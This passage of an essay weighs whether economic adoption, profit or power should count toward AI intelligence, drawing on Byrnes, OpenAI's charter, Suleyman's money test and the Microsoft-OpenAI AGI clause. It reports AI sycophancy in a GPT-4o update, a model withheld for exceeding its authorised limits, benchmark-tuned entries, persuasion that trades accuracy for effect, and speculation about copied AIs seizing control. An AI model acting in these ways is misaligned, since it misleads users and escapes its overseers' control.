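Other readers thought the essay had overlooked the body. Humans throw better than any other animal, and sweating lets them chase prey until it collapses from the heat. These readers were half joking, but it does matter how much of human success we credit to intelligence. The Moon landing and the invention of money were also the work of many people over many generations. They show what human brains can achieve together, with good hands and a long history, but they are much weaker evidence of how far one clever newcomer would get.

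### The capable immigrant

Patel quotes the core of an argument about that newcomer from a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. People often say that new technologies take a long time to spread through an economy. Byrnes tells them to ask how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to fit in immediately. Whatever the answer, he argues, AGI will be able to do it too.

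He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do. It could start and run a company, carry out research, learn new skills, and operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control after very little practice. He didn't think such a system existed in 2025. He wrote that a language model asked to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn".

Byrnes had made the comparison before, in a comment on an online forum. He wrote that AI should take decades to settle into the economy if it is like other technologies, but years, months or even weeks if it is like an immigrant who is already educated, familiar with the culture and entrepreneurial. Such an immigrant still needs some training on the job, but she finds the opportunities herself, whereas other people have to find them for a technology. He also pointed out that evolution produced a single kind of brain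 that could learn farming, truck driving and architecture, rather than a different kind for each job. He expected AGI to come from a new kind of learning algorithm in the same way.

This applies the second position to work. A capable agent spots openings, learns how a place runs and gets people to take a chance on it, so an AI that can't do these things lacks some of the immigrant's ability. Patel reasons in the opposite direction, inferring missing ability from missing revenue.

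One forum participant disputed the premise, doubting that the typical immigrant integrates to any notable extent within months. The participant granted that someone with high rank and a good reputation at home might become a managing director at JPMorgan Chase and soon run an important desk, but put that person above the 99.99th percentile of immigrants. A second participant replied that people have to eat, which is hard to do without working. The first answered that anyone in a rich country can get by on odd jobs, which is very different from running a trading desk. The second then asked what the world would look like if immigrants did integrate quickly, but nobody answered.

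They were talking about two kinds of uptake. An immigrant can quickly find somebody who will pay her for something, but finding work that uses everything she can do may take years, because the better jobs depend on how much other people already trust her. If AGI followed the same path, it would be used across the economy within months, mostly for work well below its ability. Byrnes can reply that he did not mean typical immigrants. He specifies people who are already skilled and enterprising, and in the forum version he adds that they already know the culture. But this makes the premise easier to accept by assuming that the newcomer starts with much of what she would otherwise have to earn.

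A different participant thought the important distinction was between tools and replacements. Artists keep learning new tricks in their software for decades, but an employer can replace an artist in minutes once a program is good enough. The participant had been asking artists for quotes on decorative initial letters for a website, and was facing months of correspondence and a bill of thousands of dollars. When image generators became reasonably good at the job, the participant gave up on the artists that same night, partly because using a generator involved no negotiation or paperwork.

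This example supports Byrnes on speed but counts against his explanation for it. The image generator was in paid use overnight without any of the immigrant's initiative. The customer had a well-defined job and came looking for the tool, so it didn't need to find a customer or win anyone's trust. The skill of winning acceptance matters much more when nobody has defined the job yet, as with the missing invoices.

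The same participant mentioned settlers who arrive in wagons, build a town and start displacing the people who already live there, without needing their acceptance. Byrnes makes a related complaint about economics courses, which teach that trading with others is better than acting alone. He writes that killing people and taking their belongings is sometimes more profitable, and he worries that this might be true for a powerful AI. Legg and Hutter's definition would also count such killing and taking as success. Winning acceptance is one way to achieve goals among other people, and an agent may need it less as it becomes more powerful.

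### What the immigrant has and the AI lacks

An obvious reply to Byrnes is that his immigrant arrives with legal standing, a body and perhaps a reputation, none of which is an ability. If these advantages explain why she fits in so quickly, an AI with exactly her abilities might still go unused for years.

Legal standing is the most serious of the three. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognise her degree may not be allowed to practise. An AI system has even less legal standing, because it can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name. This matters less when it works inside a firm, which can sign for it, and much more when it tries to found a company, as Byrnes expects AGI to do. It could persuade a person to front the company, which would be a good demonstration of the skill. But some obstacles apply to work because an AI did it, as the property firm found when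 it tried to insure its AI agent, and the agent's persuasiveness wouldn't have helped much with that.

The lack of a body is less of a problem for Byrnes's position. When one reader objected that current AI systems can't deal with the many small difficulties of physical work, Byrnes pointed out that his definition already includes operating robots by remote control, and the reader conceded. Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because people can learn to do useful work through existing robots with very little training. A machine that learned as people do could use the same hardware. A bookkeeper hardly needs a body in any case, since they can email the fish supplier, though going to the market in person might work better.

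Reputation could favour either side. An immigrant may know nobody in her new country and have to earn trust from nothing, just as the AI does. Patel thinks the AI might even have the advantage. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that has checked one copy of an AGI could run as many more as it liked without checking again. But the copies would also share their faults, so if one invents a restaurant's invoices, every client has a reason to worry about all the others.

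Trust may also depend on more than a good record, and past a certain point an agent's obvious skill at winning trust could become a reason to withhold it. The forum post *intelligence as privilege escalation*, about why the most powerful politicians are not the cleverest people, describes power as an asset that its holder can only partly transfer to someone else. It adds that voters often have good reason not to want a schemer as leader, because they can more easily check that a person of plain principles will serve their interests. An insurer might be wary, for the same reason, of an AI system that is extremely good at persuading insurers.

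These differences weaken Byrnes's forecast more than they weaken the second position. The forecast depends on an AI having both the immigrant's abilities and something close to her standing. The second position requires only that her way of finding a place involves real skill, and her visa doesn't make that less true. The firm could compare her skill with the AI's by giving both the same standing and counting the restaurant owners each wins over, much as a researcher could compare proposals made to underwriters.

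## Third position: success in the economy is the measure

The accounting firm could compare how much money the immigrant and the AI each bring in, without first giving them equal standing. People who take the third position judge intelligence by results like this, but they disagree about which results count. Some use economically valuable work, some use money earned, and some use the growth of the whole economy. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

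### Outperforming people at valuable work

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018 and is still on the company's website. In April 2026 OpenAI added *Our principles*, which keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the tone of the principles as more political and more concerned with the present.

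The charter's definition measures ability, despite the word "economically". The system has to do economically valuable work better than people, but nobody has to use it. The uninsured system therefore gets as much credit after the insurer's ban as before. This is close to the first position, since Morris and colleagues also want to test systems on tasks that people value, but they put autonomy on a separate scale, while the charter requires it. The charter's definition also leaves out most unpaid work. A system that was superb at settling family quarrels would get little credit for it, because people mostly do that for free.

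What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes as AI takes over jobs. If AI did bookkeeping for almost nothing, the price of bookkeeping would collapse, so it would make up a smaller share of the economy, and the former bookkeepers would move into jobs that AI can't do yet. Systems could take over one occupation after another and never reach "most". Counting only the jobs that existed in a particular year would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose the year.

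### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). The AI would have to invent a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale. Suleyman meant this to replace the Turing test, in which a person has a text conversation with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. He no longer thought passing the Turing test meant much, because chatbots had become so good at imitating people.

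ACS's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes a column in which Suleyman wants an AI to do much more than produce a strategy and some marketing copy. He gives it a few months and expects it to negotiate contracts and run the marketing with very little human oversight. The article contrasts this with an experiment from March 2023, when the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 $100 and asked it to act as an entrepreneur. Its plan was for him to buy a cheap web address and set up a site about eco-friendly products, with links to shops that would pay him a commission.

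The test covers a lot of the skill that the second position adds to intelligence, because the AI has to get manufacturers and customers to deal with it. But Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know whether the machine could make a meaningful difference in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". He called a system that could do so "artificial capable intelligence" and distinguished it from AGI. So his test gives little support to anyone who wants to redefine intelligence.

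Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that most people would fail Suleyman's test, and that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could pass it given enough time. The time limit answers the second objection, since mutual funds don't grow tenfold in a few months. The first is harder to answer. Suleyman's supporters can say that passing is good evidence of ability, even if failing is only weak evidence of its absence. Most intelligent people would lose a chess tournament, for example. But then the test can't define intelligence, because many capable systems would fail it.

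Luck also matters. Suppose a developer starts a hundred copies of one system, each with $100,000 and a 5% chance of launching a hit. About five copies will pass, and the developer can advertise those five, although all hundred have the same ability. A fairer test would average the earnings of all hundred copies.

Fortune reported that Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, or by mid-2025. In 2025, Byrnes doubted that language models could run companies, which suggests he didn't think AI was close to passing.

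### A profit threshold in a contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle whether it has. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced how the two companies dealt with this.

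In December 2024 a news site, The Information, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In The Decoder's account of the same report, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems must both outperform people at most commercially valuable work, as in the charter, and generate about $100 billion in returns.

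"Have the ability to generate" and "generate" differ in the same way as the first and third positions. A system that could earn $100 billion, but doesn't because every insurer in the world bans it, meets the first wording but not the second. The companies hadn't disclosed the agreement, so readers of the news had only these summaries.

On either wording, the threshold came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from research on intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports on planning documents from early 2023, when Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. If the investors had negotiated for twice as much, OpenAI would have needed twice the profit to count as having AGI. Profit also depends on costs and competitors, so a rival that gave away an equally good model would have made the threshold harder to reach, even if OpenAI's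 models were no worse.

Defining intelligence by profit is absurd, but the companies needed a way to decide when Microsoft's rights would end, and profit is at least measurable.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement gives no criteria, so it's unclear whether the panel would have considered ability, money or something else. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. But OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI.

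The companies dropped that link six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusive rights in return for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

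### The world growing at 10%

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed AGI declarations well before that. In February 2025 he told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that the industry claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which normally means raising a test score without improving what the test is supposed to measure. He said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". World growth has recently been about 3% a year. For developed countries he mentioned 5% after inflation. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in a year. Nadella made a similar case at an investor's annual meeting in March 2025, according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet*.

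This benchmark measures change in the economy. It's sensible for Nadella to watch, since he was explaining why Microsoft shouldn't build data centres without checking that customers get value from them. He also expected the main winners to be the businesses that use AI, rather than technology companies.

Economic growth is much less useful for judging a particular system. Systems X and Y work in the same economy, so we can't tell from its growth rate which of them is more intelligent. Growth can also jump for other reasons, such as recovery from a war. Nadella himself told Patel that putting AI to work would be "a real challenge", because firms have to change how they operate. He recalled that before email and spreadsheets, a multinational made its forecasts by sending faxes and having people enter the numbers. If firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, growth will lag behind what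 the tool can do.

The insurer's ban shows what each of these proposals is measuring:

| Proposal | What it counts | Does the ban lower the uninsured system's result? | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Ability to do valued work | No | Still on OpenAI's website |
| Suleyman's test | Money earned in a trial | Yes, if a similar ban stops it from trading | A proposal from 2023 |
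| $100 billion threshold | Ability to earn profits, or profits earned, depending on the account | No on the first reading, yes on the second | Scrapped with the AGI clause |
| Expert panel | Criteria not announced | Unknown | Scrapped with the AGI clause |
| Nadella's benchmark | Change in the economy | Yes, by a tiny amount | Far from met |

### What markets test well

The best argument for looking at economic results is that a paying customer tests the whole job. The restaurant's owner wants correct accounts, and she doesn't care whether her bookkeeper failed at arithmetic or at getting an invoice from the fish supplier. The test-passer got a near-perfect score on a test for which somebody had already collected the documents. In Suleyman's test, an AI that designs a wonderful product but picks a manufacturer that never delivers makes no money, even though it would score well for design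 on a benchmark that graded each step separately.

A market test is also hard to pass by memorising answers. A developer can train a system on old exam questions, but nobody knows in advance what shoppers will want. Success itself changes what is profitable. If an AI makes a fortune from a folding dog bowl, other sellers copy it and the profit disappears, so the next AI can't succeed by selling the same bowl.

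Another advantage is that customers judge the system instead of its developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set a goal of an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A company that sets the standard after seeing its own results can hardly fail. Customers have a reason to be stricter because they are spending their own money.

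These are good reasons to treat market success as evidence of practical effectiveness, especially when the competing systems have similar prices, legal standing and sales teams. The third position goes further by making success the measure of intelligence, so a more successful system counts as more intelligent even when it is less capable.

### Ability that nobody can buy

A system can be capable without succeeding in the economy, for example because its developer keeps it off the market. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision meant the model would earn nothing from the public in October, but it didn't change the model's abilities.

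A defender of the third position could reply that workers who exceed their authority are less valuable. The accounting firm wouldn't want a bookkeeper who logged into the fish supplier's computer to get an invoice, so perhaps customers would have valued Astra less too. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a prediction about what customers would have done if OpenAI had released the model. If the measure is the money a system actually earns, a highly intelligent but dangerous system gets the same score as a useless one as long as nobody can buy either.

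Mathematics gives a clearer example. In October 2026, The Next Web reported, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. A proof that passes this check is correct before anyone has bought the model or read the manuscript. Its economic value could take much longer to appear, as it did with prime numbers, which mathematicians studied for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt payments.

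The charter's definition works well for withheld models, though it would give credit for the mathematics only as far as mathematical research is economically valuable. The $100 billion threshold also works if a model only has to be able to earn the money. But somebody would then have to estimate what an unreleased model could earn, and much of the appeal of a market test was that it would replace evidence like a developer's forecast of its own profits.

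### Popular without being better

A product can also succeed more than its benefits justify. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts and encouraged their anger.

OpenAI's account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how approval can mislead a developer. Developers train a model partly by rewarding good answers. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead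 because the test scores and the users' reactions were good.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users campaigned to get it back, many saying they missed its warmth, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. The model they wanted was not the April version, which had lasted only a few days. The campaign shows that people can be fiercely loyal to a model for reasons that have little to do with how well it solves problems. This does not mean GPT-4o was useless to them, since comfort and good company are benefits.

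Rankings of models show a similar gap. The website LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. ARC-AGI, Chollet's benchmark, tests whether a system can work out a rule for changing coloured grids from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was at or near the top of LMArena but solved only about a tenth of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's o3-mini solved about a third on its most thorough setting but ranked well below GPT-4.5 on LMArena.

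The voters weren't necessarily wrong. Someone who wants a tactful email to a landlord may have no use for a model that is good at grid puzzles. But LMArena found that longer answers and heavier formatting win votes, and it now offers a ranking that adjusts for them. Developers can exploit such tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which came second. The publicly released version later ranked about thirtieth.

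A system may also be able to talk people into using it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is good evidence for the second position's claim that winning people over is a skill, and that a machine can have it. It also counts against treating the result of persuasion as a measure of benefit. The amount raised shows how well the system persuaded, and would be just as high for a badly run charity if the donors didn't know it was badly run.

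An earlier experiment suggests that making a model more persuasive can even lower its quality. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far conversations with 19 language models changed the views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Models became more persuasive mainly when they included more factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A developer who rewarded a model only for closing sales would have reason to worry about the same trade-off, although a sales pitch to an accounting firm differs from a political conversation in that the firm can ask for a trial.

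Adoption can reward flattery, dependence and bundling, none of which helps the user much. Flattery works because people see at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may not discover a mistake in the accounts until a tax inspection. Dependence keeps people using a product after they have stopped benefiting from it. A system that taught the accounting firm's staff to answer tax questions themselves would be used less each month, while one that stored the firm's records in a format no other program could read would keep the firm as a customer for years. Bundling can get a product widely adopted before anyone has compared it with the alternatives, as may have happened with the popular system.

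### Would buyers notice in the end?

Defenders of the third position can answer that all of this concerns quick or careless choices. Over several years, informed customers should abandon products that flatter them and keep the ones that help. If the partners see no benefit in their timesheets at the end of the quarter, they can cancel their subscription to the popular system. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, partly because users publicly complained. When it announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people didn't have the option of choosing GPT-4o, and few people change a default setting.

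Nadella gave Patel some support for this answer where the customers are companies. He said corporate buyers insist on several suppliers, which makes it hard for one product to take the whole market. He was less confident about consumers. He thought ChatGPT had turned an early lead into a lasting advantage, and that some consumer markets end up with a single winner. Buyers with several suppliers can compare them and leave a bad one, while people who use whatever app they tried first learn much less about the alternatives.

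Time doesn't always help. People have known for decades that smoking kills, and many still smoke. Some customers can't judge what they are buying even after years of use. The restaurant's owner pays for accounts because she can't do them herself, so she could be content with invented figures until somebody audits her. The firm also becomes more dependent on the system over time, because it has more records to move and fewer staff who remember how to work without it.

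So the defender has to specify that the buyers are well informed, can check the results and can leave easily. Those conditions would rule out much of the adoption that comes from flattery and bundling. But few real markets meet all of them, so the measure becomes what people would adopt under better conditions instead of what they have adopted. A withheld model or the uninsured system could do well on that measure. The accounting firm could get a fair idea of the answer by trying a system on a few clients for several months and having someone audit the books, without knowing how many other firms had bought it.

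## Does uptake belong to the system or to its surroundings?

In December 2025, Patel took missing revenue as a sign that AI systems lacked some ability. By May 2026, he was warning against confusing intelligence with power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

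### Authority, trust and a pauper's grave

Patel considers defining intelligence more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract concepts. But the people who run the world don't stand out for that skill, and he suspects that extreme power correlates with it even more weakly than with height.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Trump can do so much because hundreds of millions of people accept the US government, which gives him his authority, as legitimate. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about this because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. In Go, for example, neither player starts with the kind of authority a president has.

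Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding. Patel doubts that this gives the systems much power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody.

His other example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. Trevithick gained little from his ability, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel adds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The national comparison is shaky, because many countries' IQ figures come from poor samples, and wealth can raise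 test scores through schooling and nutrition.

Trevithick's case also shows that adoption and earnings are different kinds of success. High-pressure steam went on to drive locomotives all over the world, but he didn't get the money. He therefore counts as a failure if we measure intelligence by earnings, and as very successful if we measure it by the spread of an invention. The second measure also implies that he became more intelligent after he died, because the use of high-pressure steam kept spreading.

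### What readers answered

One reader of Patel's essay argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too. The reader asked whether Trump would be more effective with 10 extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Intelligence can help people gain power even though physicists don't run the world. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The most powerful person in a country of 3.5 million would be about five standard deviations above average in power. Their expected intelligence would be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 122. Roughly 7% of the population, or more than 200,000 people, would score higher than that.

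Another reader found the distinction useful but limited, because it treats intelligence as mainly abstract or technical ability, while power often depends on a wider range of abilities. A supporter of the second position would agree. A definition of intelligence can include understanding people and winning them over without counting the presidency itself as intelligence, so it doesn't have to follow Patel's essay in choosing between manipulating abstract concepts and getting your way.

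Other replies were about AIs that can copy themselves. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argued that people have to pool their abilities, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. The commenter suggested that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and that thousands of near-identical copies could work together towards the same goals. Humans, the commenter thought, would find this difficult to prevent or even detect.

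A system can use copies of itself in place of colleagues, but making copies doesn't give it permission it lacks. A thousand copies of the uninsured system couldn't read the invoices in the brother's inbox unless he let them in or they broke in. The commenter partly allows for this by adding that such systems would gain control so long as people create them and give them the opportunity.

### Capability and power

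A year before Patel's essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also separated intelligence from power. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They complain that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts" that have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They say we should study power to work out how AI will affect the world.

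They would therefore count the insurer's ban as a limit on the uninsured system's power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many limits on AI systems are external and should stay that way, because an AI can't remove external limits by improving its own technical design. The ban would still apply if the uninsured system made itself ten times better at arithmetic.

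But people control many of these limits, and an AI might persuade them to lift one. The guide repeats a prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI systems out-persuade debate champions, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. Lifting the ban needn't be against the insurer's interests either, so the prediction may not apply to it. An external limit is therefore less secure if an AI can persuade someone to lift it.

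Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is also less clear than it looks. They argue that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, not our biology. For example, they don't think a time traveller from the ancient savannah could predict elections. If tools are part of what makes people capable, capability also depends on surroundings.

### The objection in numbers

Suppose two people, A and B, each try to achieve a range of goals. A succeeds 80% of the time with high office and 10% without it. B succeeds 60% of the time with high office and 40% without it.

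| | With office | Without office | Average if one start in ten has office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 42% |

If A holds office and B doesn't, anyone who looks only at results will see A beat B by 80% to 40%. But half of that gap comes from the office, since B would reach 60% with it. To separate the person from the position, we can imagine each of them starting many times, with office in one start out of ten. A's average is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17%, and B's is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42%.

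A does better than B when both hold office, so A isn't a fraud. A's average is higher than B's if more than 60% of the starts come with office. As with systems X and Y, somebody has to choose the weights, but a weight above 60% for starts with office would be odd, because most people aren't presidents.

The Stalin objection therefore refutes any definition that measures intelligence by actual success, including versions of the third position that count the money a system has earned. It is much weaker against a definition like Legg and Hutter's, which averages performance over many environments. Such a definition would rate Stalin by what he would probably have achieved from many different starting points, so he would get no extra credit for the Soviet state he commanded.

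Stalin might still do well. He was a cobbler's son who built up his position as the Communist Party's general secretary by controlling appointments. The forum post *intelligence as privilege escalation* describes this as reshaping the world so that it is "full of locks to which you are the key". It contrasts "keyholder" power, such as a billionaire's access to a bank account, with the ability to gain more access than anyone meant you to have. Stalin showed a lot of that ability in taking over a state, whereas someone who inherits a throne has keyholder power.

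But Stalin's rise was a single trial. Thousands of other revolutionaries wanted power, and some might have gained it if a few events had gone differently. Comparing how far people rise doesn't remove the advantage of a good start either, because, as the post points out, it's much easier to gain assets when you already have some. We would need to compare people who began in similar positions.

Part of the discomfort with calling Stalin intelligent is moral, because the word sounds like praise. But terrible people can be clever, so that discomfort doesn't make a definition absurd if it rates him as very able at getting his way.

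### Having an ability and having the chance

Philosophers would say that the insurer's ban took away the uninsured system's opportunity to use its ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players. One is at the service line with a ball and racquet, and the other is miles from any court and has no ball or racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the "specific" ability, because she has everything she needs to serve.

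According to the entry, Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if someone has it because of their internal makeup, and wide if it also depends on their surroundings. Two people who are internally identical and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. The entry also describes Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which a person can use in many circumstances, and local ones, which work only in a few. In his terms, B's ability to achieve goals is more global than A's.

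Alfred Mele points out that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in a simple sense, but had no control over it. The popular system may be on every desk only because a supplier bundled it with another program. If so, it was able to get adopted in the same simple sense.

The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, and it's debatable whether a bookkeeping system is one. But objects have dispositions, such as a glass's disposition to break when struck, and philosophers have found similar puzzles about these. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) mentions two. A glass packed in fluff doesn't break when struck, yet it is still fragile. A styrofoam cup isn't fragile, but it would seem to be if someone who hated styrofoam destroyed every cup that was struck.

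The insurer's ban is like the fluff. The uninsured system would do good work if the firm used it, and the ban only prevents that use. The supplier who bundles the popular system is more like the styrofoam hater, because bundling produces the adoption we would expect from a system that was good at winning people over.

### Keys and locks

Some philosophers think that an object's dispositions can depend on its surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick made the best-known case for this in 2003, using examples such as a key's power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power, although the key itself has not changed.

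Barack and Jaegle list her rules of thumb for recognising a disposition, and the key meets all of them. It has a typical effect, opening the door, which it produces only in certain circumstances, when someone turns it in the lock. It is true that if someone turned it, the door would open. People also talk about it as a disposition when they say "this key opens the front door".

Park (2017) disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. He argues that his own definition is simpler and fits our intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. As Park notes, Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis also held that all dispositions are internal to the object. Someone who agrees with him can say that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that it still has that power even though the front door no longer has such a lock.

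Uptake can be described in the same two ways. McKitrick's supporters can say that the uninsured system was disposed to get adopted by the accounting firm and lost that disposition when the insurer announced its ban. Their opponents can say that the system was always disposed to get adopted only by firms whose insurers allow AI, and that the ban didn't change this.

We can decide whether uptake is part of intelligence without settling this. Even if McKitrick is right that such dispositions belong to the object, having more of them needn't make the object more intelligent, just as opening more doors doesn't make a key more intelligent.

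### Two copies of one model

Suppose a developer makes two copies of the same model. It bundles one with an office program that 50 million people use and keeps the other unreleased on its own server.

| | Bundled copy | Unreleased copy |
|---|---|---|
| General ability to draft a letter | Yes | Yes |
| Opportunity to draft one for an office worker now | Yes | No |
| Disposed to get used when someone opens the office program | Yes, on McKitrick's view | No |
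| Skill of gaining uptake | The same as the other copy's | The same as the other copy's |
| Uptake | Very high | None |

The copies differ only in the rows that depend on the developer's decision. Someone who counts uptake as part of a model's intelligence has to say that the bundled copy is more intelligent and becomes more so whenever the office program sells well. Someone who instead counts the skill of gaining uptake can say that the copies are equally intelligent.

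The copies might not stay identical for long. If the developer trains the bundled copy on what its users say, it could become much better at drafting letters. Uptake would then have caused the improvement without being part of the ability. Chollet would add that the training had made the bundled copy more skilled, which doesn't by itself make it more intelligent.

### Does intelligence stop at the edge of the agent?

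Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context". The context can include the agent's tools, other agents, language and the physical environment. They therefore reject the table's assumption that we can talk about a model's ability apart from its surroundings.

They start with a battery, a wire and a socket. Connected properly, the three will light a bulb that someone screws in. No one or two of them can do this without the rest, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system.

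They then describe three people with Alzheimer's disease, adapting a story by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Notto finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. Otto has no notebook, but the street grid helps him reach the museum after some wrong turns. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, and without a notebook or a grid he can't find his car. They conclude from these cases that Notto's notebook and Otto's Manhattan belong to the system that navigates.

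An obvious objection is that a system can need something that isn't part of it. A plant can't produce oxygen without carbon dioxide, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle, who call this problem "profound", propose that something in the surroundings belongs to the intelligent system if the task can't happen without it and it isn't also present across other types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so by this test oxygen isn't part of the system.

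The accounting firm needs the insurer's permission as much for any other work it might have the system do for clients, such as payroll or tax returns, as it does for bookkeeping. Under this rule, the permission is therefore like oxygen and, surprisingly, plausibly stays outside the system even on this theory of intelligence. The restaurant's folder of invoices is a better candidate for inclusion because it matters only for the restaurant's books.

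The rule also gives strange results for useful tools. If Notto used his notebook only for directions, it would be part of the intelligent system, but if he also relied on it for shopping, phone numbers and medicine, it would seem to no longer be part of it. The agent is also present across every type of task, but Barack and Jaegle assume from the start that it belongs to the system. They don't claim that their conditions settle every case.

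Barack and Jaegle also deny that we can rank agents from different contexts on one scale of intelligence. In their example, Fred is a master toolmaker in the Stone Age, and George pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools, but his factory would keep running, though less efficiently, if he stopped paying attention. They argue that we can't assume Fred would run the company if he had grown up in George's world, because his success depended on having the right family, submitting to years of apprenticeship, and other things that might not help him there.

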